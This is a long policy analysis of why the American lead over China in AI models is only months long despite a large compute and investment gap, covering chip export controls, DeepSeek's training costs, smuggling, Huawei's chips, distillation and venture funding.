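### Why the American lead isn't longer

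Suppose that the quality of a model depended only on how much compute its developer had. A follower would then lag by the time that has passed since the leader had the same amount:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

Here the gap is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A gap of 7.2 (72% against 10%) means a lag of 15 months if compute grows fivefold a year, or 17 months if it grows fourfold. Other estimates of the gap give similar lags. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, uses a fivefold gap, which would mean a lag of 12 to 14 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ninefold gap, which would mean 16 to 19 months.

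The measured lag in 2026 has mostly been four to seven months, though some observers put it higher. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, gives six to nine months alongside a sevenfold compute gap in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November. Even nine months is far short of 15. A lag of four to seven months would be expected if American developers had only about 1.6 to 2.6 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Several factors could explain the difference.

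The formula assumes that a developer who uses last year's amount of compute will get last year's model. But a Chinese developer with last year's compute can also use any of this year's methods that have leaked or been published, and better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed. OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute, and that the Transformer, a new network design, beat an older translation system three years later with 61 times less.

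If methods improve threefold a year and reach both countries at once, the lag depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, which grows 12-fold to 15-fold a year for the leader. A 7.2-fold gap in chips then gives a lag of about nine months, so the spread of methods alone could explain much of the puzzle. If methods instead improve 60-fold a year, as MIRI estimates, the lag would be about four months. The measured lags lie between these two results. However, MIRI's figure isn't independent support, because it measures how little compute followers need to catch up, which is what needs explaining.

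Methods also seem to spread when nobody publishes them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without describing how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Knowing that long reasoning worked was presumably a large part of what DeepSeek needed.

Chinese developers may also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called *distillation*. This gives them some of the benefit of the compute that went into the American models without paying for it. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts told the magazine that it was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten controls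 on compute. Anthropic competes with these companies, which is a reason to treat its complaint with caution but doesn't make it false.

There is no public estimate of how many months distillation takes off Chinese models' lag. A crackdown on distillation could provide one if the lag grew afterwards. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may reach nine months, but attributes this to export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips as well as the crackdown. Because all three are happening at once, it will be hard to tell which mattered.

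**How companies and uses divide the chips.** The AI Futures Project answers the puzzle by noting that no country trains a model on all its chips. A model's ability depends on how much compute goes into a single project, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. Much American compute doesn't go into frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose posts and advertisements.

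There is little sign so far that Chinese companies concentrate their chips better than American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. This five- to tenfold gap between two leading developers is about the same as the gap between the two countries, so dividing each country's chips among several firms doesn't help the country with fewer chips. Brookings also describes Chinese start-ups as especially short of compute.

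The division of compute between research and serving users is a better candidate. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to spend much of its compute on answering them, which leaves less for research. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, which suggests that they have less to serve, though revenue exaggerates the difference because they also charge much less. And when a developer publishes its weights, other companies, including American ones, can run the model on their own chips. The gap in compute for research may therefore be smaller than sevenfold. Nobody outside the companies knows how much smaller, because Chinese developers don't publish this split either.

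The compute counts leave out the foreign chips that Chinese developers rent, which narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Under the formula, each halving of the gap shortens the predicted lag by about five or six months. If Chinese developers had as much compute in foreign data centres as they have at home, about half of the difference between the predicted and measured lags would disappear.

Finally, the tests may account for part of the puzzle. Chinese models do worse when the questions are private, so the true lag could be longer than the usual estimate of four to seven months. But the error would have to be very large for the true lag to be 15 months.

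Public data can't settle how much each of these contributes, but shared methods have the best numerical support.

### Compute and the ranking of American companies

Compute poorly explains which American company leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of the Artificial Analysis index in early December 2026, yet Anthropic had clearly less compute than OpenAI a year earlier. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and its own at 1.9. xAI had less total compute than either company but ran the largest known training run, then agreed to rent Anthropic one of its main data centres, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up.

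These comparisons are limited because they use figures from the end of 2025, and Anthropic has bought compute very quickly since then. They still suggest that once companies have enough compute, as all of these did, their ranking depends on other things. This is a little like Lee's threshold, except that the amount needed to compete at the frontier has been rising four- to fivefold a year.

### What a lead in compute is good for

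Buchanan's forecast held up on the question he asked. He told policymakers to think about compute before data, the United States has kept the lead in models, and scaling was a large part of the reason. The lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips, but he didn't claim they would be equal. His retrospective splits the competition with China into three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and putting them to military use. He thinks compute "really helps" in the first. On the third, he warned that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany worked out how to use it.

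Others think a large stock of chips matters most after the models are finished. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models by December, but argued that this would matter less than the United States having far more chips to run them on. The prediction about models failed, since American models were still ahead on Epoch's index at the end of 2025. The argument about chips is harder to dismiss, because a country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model to write software or do research.

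Parrack argues that this is America's real advantage, worth more than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the work of building AI, more chips mean more artificial researchers and more experiments running at once. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its compute in one national project while the United States could not. If the argument about chips is right, the lag should grow as AI does more of the research. It hasn't clearly grown yet. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were about as far behind in December 2026 as in July.

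## What happened when China was cut off from advanced chips?

US rules made advanced chips scarce in China but never cut it off completely. Chinese developers trained on weaker chips that were still legal, on smuggled chips and on chips rented abroad, and stayed within months of the American frontier. The controls probably added a few months to China's lag, although nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The forecasts are also hard to score because some of the people who predicted that compute would matter helped write the rules.

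### From Huawei to the H20

The restrictions began with Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured Huawei's smartphone processors and its Ascend AI chips. TSMC uses American software, equipment and intellectual property, as Evdaimon explains, so Washington could block this work with export controls in May 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The first Trump administration also kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

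In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole country. Chinese chipmakers lost access to American equipment for making advanced chips, and Nvidia needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both of two limits. The first was a limit of 4,800 on what officials now call total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The second limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

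Nvidia slowed the H100's chip-to-chip links to get under the US limit on link speed and legally sold the modified chip to China as the H800. In October 2023, US officials dropped the link-speed limit and added one on performance per unit of chip area, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
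|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 | Not since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 96 | Yes, except from April to July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 141 | Case by case since January 2026 |

The H20 is better than its TPP suggests, because answering a user's question depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read the model's weights from memory, and the H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Counts in H100-equivalents don't reflect this advantage.

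Ben Buchanan, who worked on the 2022 rules, told ChinaTalk that with hindsight he would have used the 2023 limit from the start and sooner restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. His interviewer pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began.

### Washington relented, then Beijing refused

The second Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of these chips had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

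By then Beijing was the obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and admitted H200s only case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason.

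An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added some 60% to China's legal total of about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's shortage in late 2026 is therefore partly Beijing's own choice, so it is a poor test of what happens when a country is cut off from advanced chips. A government that believed the best models depended on getting as many chips as possible this year would presumably have let them in. Beijing may think self-sufficiency is worth a few months' delay, or it may have counted on its companies renting chips abroad.

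On 16 November 2026, the US issued a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip export limits by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to only about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or owned from there. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, so the effect won't be visible before 2027.

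The rule doesn't cover systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). This is a large exception because Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, a social media company, also build frontier models. The rule's effectiveness will depend on how strictly officials separate chips used to recommend products from chips used to train language models.

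In early December 2026, the US still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, though Nvidia wasn't shipping the chip there. Sales of Blackwell, the next generation, were already banned. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Congress was preparing to use the annual defence bill to write that ban into law, to last at least 18 months.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

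The best-documented Chinese response is DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The company assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to calculate the famous cost of $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, including H20s. Someone who already had DeepSeek's methods and staff could have repeated the run for about $5.6 million, but building the company cost far more.

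V3 was still impressively cheap. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that it activates only some of its parameters for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute given earlier (six operations per parameter per token) yields

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. By the same formula, training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and the two models had similar scores on many tests. DeepSeek's engineers also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, in direct response to the 2022 limit on link speed.

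Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on trend. He wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars to train a better model 9 to 12 months earlier, and that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If he was right, DeepSeek had kept up with the general improvement in methods but hadn't moved ahead of it. This conclusion suited Amodei, who wanted stricter export controls, but his arithmetic is reasonable, and Llama 3.1 was an unusually expensive model to compare V3 with.

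DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and were legal when Nvidia sold them. V3 showed how much a good team could do with a small number of nearly the best chips, but it isn't evidence of what a developer can do without advanced chips.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. It later put the cost of that extra stage at $294,000. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Developers concluded instead that cheaper methods make each additional chip more useful. OpenAI reported that its data-centre capacity roughly tripled during 2025.

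### What Chinese developers say limits them

In July 2024, before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker model designs and training doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. This suggests that the chip shortage was hurting developers who were also behind in methods.

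At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation while "we are stretched thin" by serving customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening, although Zhipu had sold shares to the public days before. Executives who complain about chips may hope to influence policy, but these remarks also made their own companies look weaker.

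The mood had changed by July. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describe the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Developers still wanted more of the best chips, and they were losing engineers' time to adapting their models to Chinese chips.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before that conference opened. On broad indexes, K3 and its successor were about one to five months behind, a much smaller gap than a sevenfold shortage of compute would suggest. However, people in the industry told Graylin that Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, through partners outside China, so the small gap is not proof that the controls failed. If Moonshot was typical, K3 shows what a Chinese team could do with rented American chips, which the November rule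 is meant to take away.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which would be roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate's range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a useful supplement to the largest single source.

Trade records support part of this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A server with eight H100s sold for roughly $300,000, so the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 85,000 chips. That is about an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate. If the estimate is right, the rest must have come by other routes.

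The best-known company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the suspected diversion in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that weak enforcement would have been the best argument against his policy, because the bureau in charge has always been underfunded, but he thought the government could fix that.

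### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), given to a House committee in April, cites these figures as a sign of substantial progress. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026.

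Progress looks much slower when measured in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both figures can be right, because China is a small part of the world market and Huawei's chips are weaker, about two generations behind according to engineers at the July conference. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

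Manufacturing holds Huawei back. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. But the world's stock of AI compute is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. If the fivefold increase takes two years, China's wafer output will grow more slowly than the world's AI compute.

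Memory may matter even more. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's if it can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory. This projection assumes that Chinese memory makers don't catch up and smugglers don't fill the gap, so it is less certain than the 2026 estimate. Some of Huawei's recent output also came from a breach of the 2020 rules that China can't count on repeating. Gregory Allen, whose 2020 guide explained why data looked decisive, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for companies secretly acting for Huawei.

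Kai-Fu Lee, then an investor in 12 Chinese chip companies, was less worried. In April 2023 he told Evdaimon that a company could usually replace a high-end chip with several mid-range ones, or many low-end ones, and "achieve roughly the same outcome". He made an exception for work that needed instant results, such as weather forecasting.

Huawei has shown that it is technically possible to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses almost four times as much electricity. Graylin judges that linking weaker chips is an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less effective for running them cheaply. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model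 on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's.

Lee's claim held up in part. Many weak chips can do the work of a strong one, but China can't make enough of them. The exception he made, for work that needs fast results, has become a large part of the industry because hundreds of millions of people now expect a chatbot to reply within seconds.

### The dispute over distillation

Some of China's progress may have come indirectly from American compute, through distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns.

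If each of the sixteen million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of V3's training data. But a small amount of the right text can be enough at the later stage, when developers teach a model to reason. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a smaller Alibaba model, with 32 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples mostly generated by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6%. Copying from an American rival is harder, because American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning and show users a summary.

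DeepSeek has denied deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The same would be true of almost any developer that has trained on the public web since 2023.

Chan thinks the distillation campaigns are serious and that governments should stop them, but that they can't fully explain China's progress. He argues that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that Chinese developers publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for instance, reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can narrow a gap but is unlikely to put a developer in the lead. A Chinese developer that relied on it would still depend on American compute.

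### Did the controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to the developers' own testimony, Huawei's small chip output and the drawbacks of every workaround. Smuggled chips cost more, access to rented ones can end when the rules change, and adapting software to Ascend chips takes engineers' time away from improving models. Graylin reports that advocates see the two-generation gap as what the controls were meant to achieve.

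Critics reply that the lag shrank while the controls were in force, as the British hacking tests suggest. They add that a later president can relax the controls, but China will keep any workarounds it has found. Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry over the longer term.

The lag has shrunk, but it might have shrunk faster if China had had more chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. For a rough estimate, suppose that China had kept buying at that rate and now had 22% of the world's compute instead of 10%. If every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the American share would have been about 62%, which is 2.8 times China's instead of 7.2 times. The earlier calculation, which assumes that methods improve threefold a year and spread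 at once, then gives a lag of about five months instead of nine.

This estimate attributes about four months of the lag to the controls. That is probably too high, because the same calculation predicts a longer lag than most tests have found. Chinese companies were also stockpiling chips in 2023, and they had less money than their American rivals to keep buying at that pace. But only very different assumptions would bring the effect down to zero.

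The claim that the controls hastened efficiency is partly true. Chan describes the Chinese push for efficiency as largely a result of necessity, and the H800's slow links between chips clearly led to some of DeepSeek's engineering. But American companies also want lower costs and can read DeepSeek's papers. A published method helps both countries, so it narrows the gap only if China gains more from it.

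The evidence on domestic chips is stronger, although Beijing had already set out in 2014, before the controls, to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. The controls changed the incentives of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them. So far this has created a protected market for Huawei and its domestic competitors, but Epoch AI's projections to 2028 show no sign that they are catching up with Nvidia.

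Open-weight releases are the hardest development to attribute to the export controls. Releasing weights does suit a company that lacks the chips to serve users worldwide, because those users supply their own chips. But Meta, which had plenty of chips, also released the weights of its Llama models. Chinese developers told Graylin that their reasons were commercial, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

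Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". The evidence for the narrow success is stronger. The broader losses mostly concern what China's chip industry will be able to do in the 2030s.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Buchanan argued in 2020 that the United States could hold an advantage over China in compute, and in 2021 and 2022 he helped secure that advantage from the White House. His colleagues there included Saif Khan, who had co-written CSET's 2020 report on AI chips. "Many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020," Buchanan recalled. Because he helped bring about what he had predicted, he shouldn't get full credit for the forecast.

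Buchanan's claim that more compute produces better models doesn't depend on American policy, and the scaling laws, GPT-3 and its successors confirm it. The American lead in models also came before the controls could have had much effect. GPT-4 finished training before October 2022, and the best Chinese model was still far behind it seven months later. The controls may explain the size and persistence of the American lead in compute, though American companies would probably have had about three times China's compute without them, if the estimate above is roughly right.

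Buchanan's article had also called compute a point of leverage that a government could use against a rival. The chip controls tested that claim, so they can't count as interference with it. The United States used the leverage, and China slowed down but didn't stop. Buchanan has since said that a lead in compute only gains time, which fits this result better than a stronger claim would.

Eric Schmidt warned in 2017 that China would catch up quickly in AI after about five years. He later chaired a national commission on AI that in 2021 advised the government to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. If the export controls that followed are part of the reason China hasn't drawn level, then Schmidt's warning helped to make his forecast wrong. They don't explain why his date was wrong, though, because the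 October 2022 rules came only a month before his five years ran out.

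## Did capital decide who leads?

Capital explains part of the American lead, because developers spend it on chips and salaries, but it can't explain why the lead is so small. American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025 but led by only a matter of months. Observers who relied on start-up funding as a guide in 2018 wrongly expected China to lead. OpenAI correctly predicted that the best models would require billions of dollars, though it was forecasting its own needs rather than which country would lead.

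### The year China led in start-up funding

In February 2018 CB Insights, a New York firm that tracks start-up investment, reported that AI start-ups had raised $15.2 billion worldwide in 2017. Chinese companies took 48% of it and American companies 38%, which put China ahead for the first time. Kai-Fu Lee cited the 48% in *AI Superpowers* as evidence that Chinese investors had answered the government's call in its 2017 plan. In early 2025 The Wire China listed the figure among the reasons it had once seemed that China might dominate AI.

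The same data supported that reading less than the headline did. American start-ups made half of the year's deals and Chinese ones only 9%, so the average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one. China's share depended on a few very large deals, many of them in face recognition and chips. CB Insights also sorted the money by the start-up's location, not the investor's. Lee credited Chinese investors, but foreigners were investing too. Qualcomm, the American chipmaker, invested in the Chinese face-recognition company SenseTime that November.

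Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* describes a collapse in China's private venture capital after 2021, which left state-backed investors to fill part of the gap. Government-led funds supplied 41% of the money in Chinese investment funds in 2023, up from 30% in 2020. Including state-owned companies raises the state's share to 78%. By 2025 China's share of the world's AI venture capital was 5% and the American share was 75%, according to OECD estimates in JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The 48% figure was a poor guide to whether China would lead. It reflected one good year for a few companies, which didn't go on to build the best language models.

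### How much was the Chinese state spending?

Other observers worried more about the Chinese government's money. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't explain how she arrived at these figures or say whose spending they covered. Commentators soon treated the $70 billion as government research money, and an article in The Hill compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Chinese announcements encouraged such comparisons. In May 2018 the city of Tianjin alone promised an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, about $16 billion.

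Some analysts were sceptical from the start. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) asked how much difference special funding would make. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) found it unclear how much of the announced money was being spent, or on what.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in the CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tried to work out how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research in 2018. China's finance ministry published its total research spending for that year but not the part that went to AI. So they took a well-documented programme for each kind of research, estimated what share of it concerned AI, and applied that share to the ministry's total.

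For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from China's main science foundation. A keyword search found 1,268 grants on AI, which received 3.1% of the money, while the share in the foundation's own accounts was between 1.2% and 3.2%. For applied research, they read 40 calls for proposals describing 594 projects. Of these, 22 concerned AI under a strict definition, and 85 did under a generous one that included robots and "smart" systems. Their estimate for military research was mostly guesswork. They presumed that at least some of the science spending the ministry left unexplained was military. To get an upper limit, they counted all of it as military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They then assumed that 60% of the military money went to research and that the armed forces gave AI about the same priority as civilian agencies did.

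| Kind of research | China's total, 2018 | Share on AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact total, but they were fairly sure that China wasn't spending tens of billions a year on AI. Their estimated range was of the same order of magnitude as what the US government planned to spend in 2020.

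Acharya and Arnold made a separate estimate for *guidance funds*, in which a government body puts in some money and asks private investors and state companies to add much more. They found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had raised at most a third of what they announced, so the 48 had at most about $209 billion. Even a fast-moving fund invested only about a fifth of its capital each year. At that rate the 48 would invest about $40 billion a year, most of it in technologies other than AI. They concluded that the funds had put at most $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and probably less.

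General Jamieson's own forecast is too vague to test because she didn't define "AI systems". The popular version, that Beijing would spend $70 billion a year on AI research by 2020, almost certainly failed, since public spending would have had to grow at least eightfold in two years. Acharya and Arnold also expected a comparison including private investment to favour the United States, and it has ever since.

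### OpenAI's bet on billions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its charter, published in April 2018, it said it expected to need to "marshal substantial resources" to carry out its mission. A month later its researchers published their analysis of how fast training compute was growing, so they knew the resources were needed for compute. That December Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, wrote in an email that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI released the email in 2024.

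In March 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Donors were unlikely to give that much, so OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could sell shares in its profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and supplied the machines on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

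This forecast held up for the reason OpenAI gave. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examines the accounts of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu. Each spent more on compute than on everything else combined, and its total spending was two to three times its revenue. A developer therefore needs investors who will cover large losses for years. OpenAI's claim doesn't name a country, so a national forecast also had to assume that American developers would find such investors more easily than Chinese ones. Few people said so in 2018, when the CB Insights figure suggested the opposite.

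### How large is the American advantage?

According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford put private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. The article also reports Stanford's warning that the Chinese total is probably too low because it leaves out guidance funds and other state investment vehicles.

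State money wouldn't close much of that gap. About 25% of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026 comes from state funds and related bodies, according to a Rhodium Group estimate in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). If the share was the same in 2025, and Stanford missed all of it, the Chinese total would rise to about $16.5 billion and the American total would still be 17 times as large. Stanford may also have counted some state money as private. The data company WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which appears on the company's register of direct shareholders.

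Companies' spending from their own profits matters more. Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models largely with income from shopping and advertising, and DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund, so little of what three of China's best developers spent counted as private investment in 2025. Google's and Meta's spending on their own data centres isn't counted either. Including such spending reduces the American advantage to five- or sixfold.

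| Measure | Year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment (Stanford) | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Share of AI venture capital (OECD) | 2025 | 75% | 5% | 15 |
| Companies' capital spending on AI (JPMorganChase) | 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 |
| Data centres and AI infrastructure (Rhodium Group) | 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |

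The last row comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which covers 13 listed or state-linked Chinese companies. They are doubling their spending in 2026, but one American company can match them. Meta planned to spend $135 billion to $145 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), and Amazon $220 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals overstate spending on AI because some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

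### Why so much money bought so little time

If compute rose in proportion to spending and alone determined model quality, the lag formula used earlier would predict a lead of almost two years from a 23-fold spending advantage and about one year from a fivefold advantage. Measured lags are mostly four to seven months, so using the better measure of spending, which gives the fivefold figure, removes more than half of the gap between predicted and measured lags. The spread of methods between the two countries probably explains much of the rest.

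American companies also spend heavily on things that don't improve their next model. OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year serving free users, according to a report cited in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training.

The spending gap is also partly a result of the chip shortage. Rhodium Group found that Tencent cut its capital spending in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Tencent could not legally have bought Nvidia's best chips at any price, so chips limited it more than money did that year. Rhodium's analysts think finance now limits Chinese spending too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025 but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives the clearest example. Between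 April and June, Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% and its profit fell 75%, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI.

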